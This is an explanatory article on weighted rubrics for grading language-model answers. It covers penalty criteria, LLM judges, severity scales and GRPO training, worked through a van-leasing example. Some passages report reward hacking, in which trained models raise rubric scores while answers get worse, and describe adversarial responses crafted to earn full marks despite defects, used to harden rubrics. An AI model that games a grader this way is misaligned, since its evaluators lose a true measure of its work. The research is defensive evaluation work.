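# Rubrics with positive and negative weights for judging AI responses

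## What a rubric with positive and negative weights is

A rubric is a list of the things a grader should look for in a piece of work and how much each one counts. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers now use them to grade how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions that have no single right answer. A program can compare the result of a calculation with the correct number or run code against tests, but it can't check medical or business advice in these ways. A rubric breaks the question "is this a good answer?" into smaller questions that a grader can answer one at a time.

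Each entry in the list is a criterion, a statement about the response that is either true or false. Each criterion has a weight, the number of points it adds or removes when the response meets it. A criterion that removes points has a negative weight and is called a penalty criterion. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a collection of rubrics for questions in finance and law, criteria with positive weights describe qualities the response should have, and criteria with negative weights describe properties it should not have. One of the paper's examples of an unwanted property is "The response discusses IRC Section 355", in the rubric for a question to which that provision of US tax law is irrelevant.

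### The van rubric

Suppose a small firm asks a chatbot whether to lease or buy a van. A rubric for that question might have four rewards and three penalties.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a clear recommendation | +5 | met | met |
| Compares the cost of leasing and buying over the same period | +4 | met | met |
| States the correct tax treatment | +3 | met | not met |
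| Mentions the mileage limits in lease contracts | +2 | met | not met |
| Cites an invented tax rule | −4 | met | not met |
| Contains a section unrelated to the question | −2 | met | not met |
| Contains padding | −1 | met | not met |
| Raw sum | | 7 | 9 |

Answer A is long. It recommends leasing, compares the two costs over four years, correctly explains how the firm may deduct each of them, and warns about mileage limits. It also includes a made-up claim that a firm leasing its first van pays no tax for a year, a section on designing a logo for the van, and three slightly different wordings of the same conclusion. Answer B only recommends leasing and gives the four-year comparison.

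Answer A meets all seven criteria, including both the reward for correct tax treatment and the penalty for an invented tax rule. A response can meet both by getting the real rules right and also making one up. Answer A's raw sum is 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 − 4 − 2 − 1 = 7. Answer B meets only the criteria on the recommendation and the cost comparison, so its raw sum is 5 + 4 = 9.

### Judges and verdicts

The judge is the person or system that decides whether a response meets each criterion, and each of these decisions is a verdict. If a verdict is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", the raw sum is the total, over the whole rubric, of each weight multiplied by its verdict.

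People can do the judging, but the number of verdicts soon becomes too large for them. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Three language models served as judges, with a separate call for each criterion. The source of those rubrics usually has nine or ten criteria per conversation, which would mean about 350,000 verdicts.

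A good response earns a "yes" on a reward criterion and a "no" on a penalty criterion, so a judge that treats "yes" as general approval will get the penalties backwards. The grading instructions that Flathers and colleagues reproduce address this by telling the judge to return whether the response meets the criterion, "and not whether the response is good or not". If the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the response is concise, the correct verdict is false. If the judge answered "true" to mean that the response had passed, the response would lose points for being concise.

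Some rubrics allow a verdict between satisfied and not satisfied. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the judge can mark a criterion as partially satisfied, which counts for half its weight. This also applies to penalties, so a mildly padded answer about the van would lose half a point.

The raw sum of a response's points can be negative. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows a rubric for a question from a clinician whose haemophilia patient keeps bleeding into a joint while the blood pressure drops. The rubric gives 10 points for an instruction to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 if the response fails to send the user to emergency help. The graded response mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never told the user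 to call anyone, so its raw sum was 7 − 10 = −3.

### Four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on rubrics of this kind comes from four benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers compare models.

ResearchRubrics (Sharma et al.) has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria for "deep research" agents, which search the web in many steps and write a long report. Human experts wrote all the criteria, with weights from −5 to +5. The negative criteria penalize factual errors, irrelevance and verbosity.

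PRBench has 1,100 tasks in finance and law and 19,356 criteria, each with a whole-number weight from −10 to +10. Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals, who wrote them using questions from their own work or from clients.

*MOREBENCH* (2025) introduces MoReBench, a benchmark with 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. It mainly grades the reasoning a model produces to reach its answer. Each criterion has a weight between −3 and +3, and fewer than one in ten criteria have negative weights.

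OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, which physicians wrote separately for each conversation. Each criterion is worth from −10 to +10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes that a single conversation can score below zero, although the published average cannot.

### Two uses of the sum

The obvious use of rubric scores is to compare models. Researchers give several models the same prompts, grade every response, adjust the scores for the size of each rubric, and average them. On ResearchRubrics, Google's Gemini agent came first with 67.7% of the available points, ahead of OpenAI's agent with 66.4% and Perplexity's with 56.6%. Developers can also use the scores to rank several responses from one model and keep only the best as training examples. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes that use, but it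 defines every weight as zero or more, so faults can't subtract points.

The sum can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where training adjusts a model, known as the policy, to make responses with high rewards more likely. For open-ended questions, the reward has usually come from a reward model, a second model trained on many human choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, note that a reward model needs large numbers of comparisons and tends to rely on surface features such as length and formatting. A rubric score can replace it, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes rubric rewards as easier to interpret and less prone to over-optimisation than a single preference score. Gunjal and colleagues also point out that the older practice of rewarding a correct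 final answer in mathematics is a special case of a rubric reward, with one criterion and a weight of 1.

Their training procedure, like that of much later work, is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues).
2. The judge grades each response against the rubric, and the verdicts give each one a score.
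3. The procedure subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. Usual versions also divide by the spread of the scores.
4. Responses above the average become more likely and responses below it less likely, in proportion to the distance.

A response's score matters only relative to the scores of the others in its group. Suppose the group is just the two answers about the van. A's raw sum is 7 and B's is 9, so the average is 8, and B is one point above it and A one point below. Training pushes the policy towards B. If the three penalties are deleted from the rubric, A scores 14 and B still scores 9. The average is then 11.5, A is 2.5 points above it, and the same procedure pushes the policy towards A, the answer with the invented tax rule.

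### Why rewards alone favour long answers

If a rubric has only positive weights, nothing added to a response can lower its total, so the best strategy is to say everything that might count. According to the MoReBench paper, wordier models tend to do well on benchmarks such as HealthBench because they have more chances to meet a criterion. The paper therefore also reports a length-corrected score, which is a model's average score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length of its reasoning in characters. A small or mid-sized model led each of the five model families compared before the correction, but the largest model led in four of them afterward.

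ResearchRubrics shows a milder version of the same pattern. Reports from Gemini averaged about 7,500 words, those from OpenAI about 6,300 and those from Perplexity about 1,800, and their scores follow the same order. Within a single system the link is weaker, and length and score correlate at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for Gemini and OpenAI. Sharma and colleagues think the link is partly justified, because a longer report often contains more of what the reader needs. Their rubrics include penalties for verbosity, so including some negative weights is evidently not enough to remove the link.

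The pull can do more harm in training, because the policy has thousands of steps to learn what raises its score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions using rubrics with only positive weights. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model, but those who judged overall quality without it preferred the model from before training. Training mostly improved completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. Mahmoud and colleagues link the lower overall judgements to longer answers containing more claims, but the link is a correlation, and they did not run the same training with penalties added.

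Length may also not be the problem. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training on rubric rewards shortened answers from an average of 683 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 364 with the paper's own method and 425 with human-written rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a training run in which answers became less appropriate as their rubric scores rose. A variant of the run produced answers that were 42% shorter but no more appropriate, and the paper calls length "the vehicle, not the cause". That fits the van example, where most of the points A loses are for one false sentence. A length limit might not remove that sentence, whereas a penalty criterion penalizes it directly.

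### What a single overall mark hides

A grader could skip the list and give each answer a mark out of ten. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes a software framework for grading with rubrics, calls this holistic scoring. In analytic scoring, each criterion gets its own verdict. If a judge gives Answer A a 5, neither the owner of the van nor the developer who has to fix the model can tell whether it lost marks for the invented tax rule, the logo section or the repetition. Separate verdicts show that it earned 14 points and lost 4 for the invented tax rule, 2 for the logo section and 1 for the repetition.

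Rao and Callison-Burch add two practical reasons for judging each criterion separately. A judge that considers everything at once tends to let its impression of one quality affect its marks for the others, so that fluent prose raises the mark for accuracy. Separate verdicts also let researchers measure how much judges agree on each criterion, and so find the criteria that need rewriting.

The raw sum is also a single number, and it loses just as much information if the verdicts behind it aren't kept. An answer that compares the costs and gets the tax right, but never makes the recommendation the firm asked for, scores 7 with no errors. Answer A also scores 7, but it includes everything the firm asked for along with a false statement.

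Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a training signal. In one, the judge gave a verdict on each criterion and a fixed formula added up the weights; in the other, the judge read the whole rubric and returned a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating gave the strongest results overall, even though it was less detailed. They found fixed weights hard to tune and sometimes brittle, but easier to interpret, and left the choice to the practitioner. Storing the verdicts also lets anyone change a weight and recompute the score without running the judge again. If the penalty for the invented tax rule were 1 point instead of 4, Answer A would score 10 and overtake Answer B.

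## Writing criteria that penalise false, off-topic and padded content

Changing the weights can't correct a wrong verdict, and the three penalties in the van rubric are easy to misjudge. Applying "Cites an invented tax rule" requires knowing which tax rules exist. "Contains a section unrelated to the question" doesn't specify how far off topic a section must be to count, and "Contains padding" is mostly a matter of taste.

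### From a fault to a statement a judge can check

The remedy is to describe each fault so exactly that the judge only has to look for it.

| Fault | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Cites an invented tax rule | States that a firm leasing its first van pays no tax for a year |
| Off-topic material | Contains a section unrelated to the question | Gives advice on designing a logo for the van |
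| Padding | Contains padding | Gives the same recommendation three or more times, in the same or different words |

The usable tax criterion contains the false statement itself, so a judge who knows nothing about tax can apply it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave similar advice to the language model that wrote rubrics for *Chasing the Tail*. They listed "the response must be accurate" as too vague and rejected "Mentions the capital city of Canada" in favour of a version that includes the answer, Ottawa. They also ruled out criteria that a judge could check only by searching elsewhere.

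A criterion that names one falsehood does not penalise an answer that invents a different tax break. If there are only a few genuine tax breaks, the writer can list them and penalise any other with a criterion such as "Claims a tax break for the van other than the following two". If there are too many true answers to list, the writer has to choose between a narrow penalty that any judge can apply and a broad one ("Makes a false statement about tax") that depends on what the judge knows.

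The verb in a negative criterion also matters. A careful answer might mention the first-year exemption to warn that it doesn't exist, and it would lose points under a criterion beginning "Mentions". "States" is safer, though judges can still misapply it. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 verdicts in which the judge used for training gave credit that three stronger judges unanimously refused. In 21.1% of these cases, the training judge had checked only the broad topic and not the precise claim. All the criteria had positive weights, but the same mistake on a negative criterion would penalise an answer for discussing first-year tax at all.

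Criteria that penalise irrelevant material should use the verb "mentions" or "discusses", since the fault is bringing the subject up. The expert who wrote PRBench's criterion about IRC Section 355 had already decided that the provision was irrelevant, so the judge only has to check whether the response names it. Another PRBench rubric, for a New Hampshire lawyer whose client faces a felony charge for filming a police officer, penalises any mention of the case State v. Gerring.

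A criterion that penalises padding has to describe a pattern and say how much of it is too much, because no particular term identifies padding. It might set a limit of three repetitions of the same point. The number is arbitrary, but two readers who count will usually agree on whether a response exceeds it. Other kinds of filler, such as an opening paragraph that only rephrases the question, need their own descriptions.

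More detailed criteria don't always bring judges' verdicts closer to human ones. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the two using macro F1, on which 1 is perfect. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement on Gemini's reports from 0.733 to 0.760. When a language model then expanded each criterion into one sentence of about 100 words, with definitions and further examples, agreement fell to 0.564. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting probably shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

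### PRBench's five requirements

Akyürek and colleagues required the experts who wrote PRBench's rubrics to make each criterion correct, atomic, objective and self-contained. Together, the criteria had to cover everything without overlapping.

A criterion is correct if it contains no mistakes. If whoever wrote the van rubric has the tax rules wrong, a penalty for "false" claims will apply to answers that get them right. Experts who had not written the rubrics later reviewed every criterion and agreed with 93.9% of them, which is high but still means they disagreed with about one in sixteen.

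The rule against overlap prevents a rubric from penalising one mistake twice. Suppose the van rubric also had the criterion "Contains a factual error", worth −3. Answer A's invented tax rule would then meet both negative criteria, and the answer would lose 7 points for it instead of 4. The logo section could likewise count as both unrelated material and padding, unless the padding criterion covers only repetition.

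Overlap between a reward and a penalty is harder to spot. Answer A kept its 3 points for correct tax treatment, but a stricter judge might withhold them because the answer also invented a rule. That one false sentence would then lower the score by 7 points, 3 from the missed reward and 4 from the penalty. To prevent this, the reward criterion should list the tax deductions that the answer must explain, so that the answer's other claims don't affect whether it earns the points.

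Some pairs of criteria that seem to penalise the same fault twice are deliberate, or at least defensible. Under the HealthBench rubric for the haemophilia patient, a response that never tells the user to get emergency help scores 20 points less than one that opens with that instruction, because it misses a reward and also incurs a penalty. But a response that gives the instruction in its last paragraph neither earns the reward nor incurs the penalty, so the two criteria together distinguish between giving the instruction early, late and never.

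In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim for criteria that a response can violate one at a time while satisfying all the others, which gives a practical test for overlap. A penalty for inventing a tax rule overlaps with a penalty for factual errors, because an invented rule is a factual error. It doesn't overlap with a penalty for discussing logos, since a response can do either without the other.

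An atomic criterion checks one thing. For example, Zhang and colleagues take a criterion that requires a response to name George Washington as the first US president and say that he served two terms, and split it into two. Judges often credit a response that meets only half of a two-part criterion. This happened in 32.9% of the wrongly credited cases that Mahmoud and colleagues collected. If the criterion carried a penalty, the same error would wrongly lower the response's score, so an answer that only recommends leasing could lose points under the criterion "Invents a tax rule and recommends leasing because of it".

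A criterion needs to be objective, meaning that most readers would reach the same verdict, so that the score doesn't depend on who is judging. For example, counting repeated recommendations is an objective way to penalise padding, whereas readers may disagree about whether a response "is long-winded".

A self-contained criterion includes everything the judge needs to apply it, which matters because the judge sometimes doesn't see the question. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge only the response and one criterion. That judge could not apply "Contains a section unrelated to the question", but it could apply "Contains advice about a logo".

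### Two ways to word the same fault

The usable versions in the table are all penalty criteria. A writer could instead use an avoidance criterion, which describes the fault's absence, such as "Does not state that a firm leasing its first van pays no tax for a year", with a weight of +4.

PRBench and ResearchRubrics use penalty criteria. Akyürek and colleagues word every criterion as a check for whether something, wanted or unwanted, is present in the response. Zhang and colleagues instead require that "yes" always means the response is good, and they give every criterion a weight from 1 to 3. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, include the same requirement in their prompt for generating rubrics. They tell the model to word criteria about faults as "The response does not ..." and never to write a criterion that harmful behaviour would satisfy.

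Pan and colleagues need this rule because of how they set weights. They give the judge six paraphrased versions of each criterion and assign more weight to criteria on which its verdict stays consistent. The weight measures the judge's confidence. It is never negative and doesn't indicate whether the criterion describes a virtue or a fault, so the wording has to make that clear.

To apply a penalty criterion, the judge looks for an offending passage and can quote it. Sharma and colleagues ask their judge to return quotations as evidence, which helps to check a claimed fault. To apply an avoidance criterion, the judge has to read the whole response, find no offending passage, and then answer "yes" to a sentence containing "not". However, a developer who uses only avoidance wording doesn't have to remember which criteria count a "yes" against the response.

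### What happens when the wordings get mixed up

The wording of a criterion about a fault must match the sign of its weight. The table gives the total scores of the two van answers under all four combinations of wording and sign for the tax rule, with the other six criteria unchanged.

| Tax criterion | Weight | Answer A (invents the rule) | Answer B (does not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the false rule | −4 | 7 | 9 |
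| Does not state the false rule | +4 | 11 | 13 |
| Does not state the false rule | −4 | 11 | 5 |
| States the false rule | +4 | 15 | 9 |

The first two rows are correct, and B leads by the same 2 points in both because the change of wording adds 4 points to each answer. In the last two rows A leads by 6, so training a model on either of those rubrics would reward it for making up tax law.

These mistakes are easy to make. A writer may see that "Does not state the false rule" concerns a fault and give it a minus sign out of habit. A program that expects positive weights may strip the minus sign from a penalty. The formula printed in *MOREBENCH* contains a trap of this kind. For each scenario the score is

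s = Σ sgn(p) · r · p / Σ |p|

where p is a criterion's weight, sgn(p) is +1 or −1 according to the weight's sign, and r is 1 if the response fulfils the criterion and −1 if it doesn't. Multiplying a weight by its own sign makes it positive. If an answer meets a penalty worth −4, the top of the fraction therefore gains (−1) × 1 × (−4) = +4. The paper's text makes clear that meeting a penalty should lower the score, so anyone who implements the formula has to reverse the verdicts on penalties first. Mahmoud and colleagues build the reversal into their own formula, which credits the size of a penalty's weight to a response only when the verdict is "no".

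The judge's instructions can cause the same confusion even when the arithmetic is right. Sharma and colleagues define "satisfied" the same way for rewards and penalties, as having all required elements "present, well-developed, and appropriately detailed". The judge sees the criterion's weight but isn't told what a negative weight means. The judge also has to identify missing elements that would improve satisfaction, which for a padding criterion means identifying ways to pad the report further.

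A simple safeguard is to write a response that commits every listed fault and meets none of the positive criteria, and to grade it before any real ones. If it doesn't get the lowest possible score, a weight has the wrong sign or a verdict is reversed.

### How small a share penalties have

Rubrics contain far more rewards than penalties. In MoReBench, 8.65% of the criteria have negative weights, and nearly two thirds of those have the heaviest penalty, −3. Its experts seem to have used penalties mostly for serious faults, since only 0.74% of all criteria have a slight penalty of −1.

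Rubrics written by models can have larger shares of negative criteria. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, trained a model to write rubrics for research reports. For each of more than 5,000 questions, at least three experts chose the better of two reports. Training rewarded the model when its rubric scored the experts' choice higher. Penalties make up 21.9% of the items it writes. Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, describe a system that generates rubrics in bulk, and 291,116 of its 1,108,163 criteria (26.3%) are negative.

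Mahmoud and colleagues instead measured the share of a rubric's total weight that goes to absence-based criteria, which a response meets by being free of errors or unwanted content. They looked at HealthBench and RubricHub, the collection they took their training rubrics from.

| Rubrics | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MoReBench | Criteria with negative weights | 8.65% |
| Generator of Lv and colleagues | Items that are penalties | 21.9% |
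| ARES | Criteria with negative weights | 26.3% |
| RubricHub | Weight on absence-based criteria | 8.6% |
| HealthBench | Weight on absence-based criteria | 22.5% |

The near-match between MoReBench and RubricHub is a coincidence, since one figure counts criteria by their sign and the other adds up weight by what the criteria check. These measures can differ, as in the van rubric, where penalties are three of the seven criteria (43%) but hold 7 of the 21 points when signs are ignored (33%). Rewording all three as avoidance criteria would reduce the share of negative weights to zero but leave the absence-based share at 33%. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on likewise have no negative weights but include some checks for faults. A negative weight can also penalise missing advice rather than unwanted content, as in HealthBench's penalty for failing to send the haemophilia patient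 to emergency help.

Faults are harder to list than required content. An expert can work out from the question what a good reply about the van should include, but can't foresee every false or irrelevant addition, such as a tax holiday for first-time leasers or a section on logos. Rubric writers therefore tend to find penalties by looking at bad answers. Zhang and colleagues improved medical rubrics by showing a language model two responses at a time and asking it to add criteria that distinguished them. Only 6.6% of the changes introduced penalties or prohibitions, compared with 16.7% that required some explicit statement. The penalties came somewhat more often from pairs written by the weaker of two models (56.5% against 43.5%), which made more of the obvious mistakes.

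Common advice on choosing criteria also discourages penalties. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a response should fail about half the items in a rubric. A check for a rare but serious fault would look useless by that standard, because nearly every response passes it.

### Finding the missing faults

Li and colleagues generate rubrics that include penalties, starting from ordinary web pages and documents of the kind used to train language models. A model reads a document and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric in one step. The rubric contains positive criteria and negative ones for common failures. To vary the questions, they give each document a subject label and three imagined readers, so one medical article might produce questions for a doctor, a psychology student and a family carer. A second model discards questions that make no sense without the document, answers unfaithful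 to it, and rubrics with badly formed criteria or invalid weights. The process produced 101,847 questions, with an average of about eight positive and three negative criteria each.

A small model trained on these rubrics averaged 52.7 over seven benchmarks. The same model averaged 49.7 after learning to imitate the reference answers, and 48.3 after reinforcement learning with simple right-or-wrong rewards on other data. Its biggest gain over imitation was in following instructions, where its score rose from 46.4 to 54.9. None of these comparisons tests the rubrics without their negative criteria, so they don't show whether those criteria contributed to the gain. ARES also writes the negative criteria before anyone has answered the question, so the faults they penalise are guesses.

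Yang and colleagues' system, RubricArmor, produces the faults on purpose. It starts from an ordinary generated rubric and repeats two steps:

1. In the attack, a model writes a response meant to satisfy every criterion while still being bad, and names the defect. The attack counts only if the usual judge gives the response full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
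2. In the repair, a model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad response now falls short of full marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria have survived.

The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early if several rounds in a row produce no accepted change. In one of the paper's examples, a response to a question about the capital of France correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric gives full marks because it checks only the city's name, while the repaired rubric also checks the location.

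Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired responses in which the better one was already known, and counted how often the rubric scored it higher. RubricArmor averaged 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative, Zhang and colleagues' method, and 70.1% for rubrics from a single prompt. RubricArmor's average fell to 71.7% when it kept the adversarial aim but didn't write out the bad responses, and to 72.8% when it wrote out responses without the adversarial aim. In training, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings.

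Tkachenko and colleagues combine a similar attack with several other checks. Their system, Rubricon, drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's. It then borrows criteria from the rejected drafts and adds any needed to cover every explicit request in the question. Two kinds of probing add further criteria. In negative probing, a model writes deliberately poor responses whose flaws the rubric might miss, a reviewer without access to the rubric lists their defects, and another model call turns the uncovered defects into criteria. Completeness probing does the same with a response that tries to satisfy everything, and looks for what is still missing. Finally, Rubricon deletes any criterion that the weak model's responses pass clearly more often than the strong model's, and any that an evasive or weak response could satisfy.

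Across five benchmarks, scores from Rubricon's rubrics agreed with scores from expert rubrics 9% better than the best competing generator's did. A model trained on Rubricon's rubrics did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on the strongest rival's.

Neither RubricArmor nor Rubricon uses negative weights. Both turn each discovered defect into a requirement, which can conflict with Rubricon's last filter. An answer that says almost nothing makes no false claims, so a strict reading of the filter's rule about evasive responses would delete most avoidance criteria, including those that negative probing had just added. Penalty criteria don't have this problem because an evasive answer gains no points by not meeting them. RubricArmor also gives every criterion the same weight, so placing Paris in Asia lowers the score as much as omitting a minor detail.

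Both systems also depend on a model to recognise the defects. Most models would notice a mistake about where Paris is, but an invented rule about van leases is harder to spot. If the reviewing model takes the rule for real law, the rubric will contain no criterion against it.

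## Choosing weights on a human severity scale

Even a precisely worded penalty needs a weight. Most people would call inventing a tax rule worse than repeating a conclusion, but few could say whether it is three times as bad or ten times. Some researchers estimate weights statistically from people's choices between answers. In ResearchRubrics, PRBench and MoReBench, experts instead chose weights using a severity scale, a short list of named levels with one or more weights for each.

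### Three scales

All three benchmarks use the same six levels, with different numbers.

| Level | ResearchRubrics | PRBench | MoReBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +4, +5 | +8 to +10 | +3 |
| Important | +2, +3 | +4 to +7 | +2 |
| Slightly important | +1 | +1 to +3 | +1 |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 | −1 to −3 | −1 |
| Detrimental | −2, −3 | −4 to −7 | −2 |
| Critically detrimental | −4, −5 | −8 to −10 | −3 |

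A tangent counts as slightly detrimental on every scale. The next level down is for significant errors that leave the response usable. Akyürek and colleagues explicitly include incorrect facts at this level. Sharma and colleagues and *MOREBENCH* instead list faulty logic and poor advice, which would cover most false claims that matter. The lowest level is for errors that make a response harmful or unethical, or that wreck its reasoning.

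Sharma and colleagues also call any criterion with a weight of ±4 or ±5 mandatory. An adequate report has to meet the mandatory positive criteria and avoid what the mandatory negative ones penalize. Criteria weighted from −3 to +3 are optional.

The scales differ in how many small faults equal one large one. On MoReBench's scale, three tangents subtract as much as one harmful error. On the ResearchRubrics scale, it takes four or five. On PRBench's, the ratio depends on which weights the writer picks. Three tangents at −3 outweigh a harmful error at −8, but it takes ten tangents at −1 to match a harmful error at −10. The definitions of the levels don't support any one of these ratios, because they only rank faults, and adding up weights requires knowing how much worse one fault is than another.

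### Level first, number second

PRBench's experts choose each weight by first picking one of the six levels and then a whole number from its range. According to Akyürek and colleagues, this encourages hierarchical reasoning and reduces noise and inconsistency in the weights.

It is plausible that severity levels help experts choose consistent weights. Without the levels, an expert would have 20 numbers to choose from and no obvious reason to prefer −6 to −5. It is easier to decide whether a fault leaves the answer broadly valid or ruins it. Two experts who agree that a fault is detrimental can differ by at most three points. The levels help less with a fault near a boundary, where one expert might choose −4 and another −10.

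Akyürek and colleagues did not compare this procedure with letting experts choose a number directly. The reviewers who accepted 93.9% of PRBench's criteria judged whether each one was well constructed, accurate and relevant, so the acceptance rate isn't evidence about the weights. A proper test would have two groups of experts assign weights to the same criteria, one with the levels and one without, and compare how much the weights vary within each group.

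The second step may not always add much. In one of PRBench's sample rubrics, for a question about keeping liquid assets above the regulatory minimum during a market shock, the expert gave each of the first eight criteria the highest weight in its level. The first four are critically important and have a weight of 10, and the next four are important and have a weight of 7.

MoReBench has only one number per level, so its experts have no second step after choosing a level. Another expert reviews each rubric and can propose a different weight. MoReBench also instructs reviewers to look for groups of similar criteria whose combined weight is out of proportion, because a rubric can overweight a topic even if each weight looks reasonable. If the van rubric had separate criteria for the deposit, the monthly payments and the resale value, at 3 points each, costs would be worth 9 points and the recommendation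 only 5.

### The van rubric on each scale

The van rubric deducts 2 points for the unrelated section on logo design and 1 point for padding. Both faults are easy to classify as slightly detrimental, because the section is a tangent and padding is a minor weakness of style. On the ResearchRubrics and MoReBench scales, each would therefore have a weight of −1, so the logo section would no longer have the larger penalty. PRBench allows weights from −1 to −3 for slightly detrimental faults, which would preserve the difference.

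The invented tax rule is harder to classify. It is an incorrect fact, which is detrimental under PRBench's definitions. But a firm that believes it will pay no tax for a year may underpay and face a fine, so a rubric writer could reasonably call the claim harmful, which would make it critically detrimental. The table converts the whole rubric to each scale and shows how the choice affects the two answers. The rule gets either the heaviest weight allowed for a detrimental fault or the lightest allowed for a critically detrimental one.

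| Criterion | ResearchRubrics | PRBench | MoReBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear recommendation | +5 | +10 | +3 |
| Cost comparison | +4 | +8 | +3 |
| Correct tax treatment | +3 | +6 | +2 |
| Mileage limits | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| Unrelated section | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Padding | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Invented tax rule, if detrimental | −3 | −7 | −2 |
| Invented tax rule, if critically detrimental | −4 | −8 | −3 |
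| Answers A and B, if detrimental | 9 and 9 | 18 and 18 | 6 and 6 |
| Answers A and B, if critically detrimental | 8 and 9 | 17 and 18 | 5 and 6 |

With these weights, the answers tie on every scale if the writer rates the invented rule detrimental, and Answer B wins by a point if the writer rates it critically detrimental. The ResearchRubrics and PRBench scales also allow a lighter weight within the detrimental level, which would put Answer A ahead. The result therefore depends less on the choice of scale than on whether the writer expects the firm to act on the false claim.

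### A "calibrated human preference scale"

Sharma and colleagues say their weights follow a "calibrated human preference scale", which they say encourages people and judges to agree more consistently. Calibrating a scale means checking it against something and adjusting it. They might, for example, show people pairs of reports, one with a single fault worth −5 and the other with two faults worth −2 each, and check whether people prefer the second. Neither the main text nor the appendix describes such a check.

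The main text reports how often the judge and human graders reach the same verdict on a criterion, but two graders can agree that a report contains a false claim and still disagree about whether to deduct 2 points or 5.

The appendix offers slightly more relevant evidence for the weights. The judge and the human graders disagreed on a smaller proportion of mandatory criteria than of optional ones, which Sharma and colleagues find reassuring. But this result measures agreement about verdicts, and it could occur even if 5 were the wrong weight for mandatory criteria. Mandatory requirements may be more concrete and so easier to check, or the judge, which sees the weights, may treat a criterion differently when it is worth 5.

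In most categories, the research agents also failed mandatory criteria more often than optional ones. This suggests that the mandatory criteria are harder to meet, which doesn't necessarily make them more important.

The weights are based on considered human judgement. One expert drafted each rubric, a second reviewed it until both were satisfied, and a third made final adjustments. These experts had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and worked on subjects they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists in each question. No one has tested whether the resulting totals match what readers of the reports would prefer.

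Calling a criterion mandatory also affects the total only through its larger weight. An answer about the van that does everything well except make a recommendation earns 9 of the 14 available points, or 64%, even though the scale treats a recommendation as essential. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps in core requirements or merely a lack of polish, and they recommend looking at mandatory and optional criteria separately.

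### How writers use the levels

The weights in *MOREBENCH* show that experts use the two halves of the scale differently.

| Size of weight | Share of rewards | Share of penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 28% |
| 3 | 36% | 64% |

Rewards cluster at the middle weight level and penalties at the heaviest, so penalties make up nearly 10% of the total absolute weight, slightly more than their share of the criteria.

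The breadth of the lowest level may be another reason, besides the experts' apparent habit of saving penalties for serious faults. That level covers harmful advice, deeply unethical advice and anything that completely invalidates the reasoning. One rubric in the paper covers both harm and bad reasoning. The leader of a Himalayan expedition asks whether to continue to the summit even though one climber, Alex, has early signs of altitude sickness. The rubric has two penalties, both −3. One is for claiming that either continuing or turning back is universally correct, and the other is for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague, which could kill someone. The scale has nothing below −3, so the writer could have separated the two faults only by reducing the first penalty to −2.

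Akyürek and colleagues observe that on PRBench's wider scale, experts use weights at both ends more often in law than in finance. Legal questions may have more requirements that the whole answer depends on, such as a filing deadline or the correct jurisdiction, or lawyers may be more willing to call something critical. Since experts wrote only on their own subjects, the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference could still affect any comparison between the two fields, because one missed criterion will tend to move a score further where weights are more extreme.

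### Testing the order of the weights

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested weights more directly in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. They took 60 rubrics written by human experts, half from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and half from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks that a model does by typing commands. They asked a panel of five whether each criterion was essential, then checked whether the essential criteria had the larger weights.

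OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model simulated the panel by inventing five experts for each task and answering as each of them. The panel for a review of how ambulance crews had handled heart attacks, for example, included a medical director, a cardiologist and a documentation auditor.

The votes on each criterion give its content validity ratio, a measure from educational and workplace testing:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

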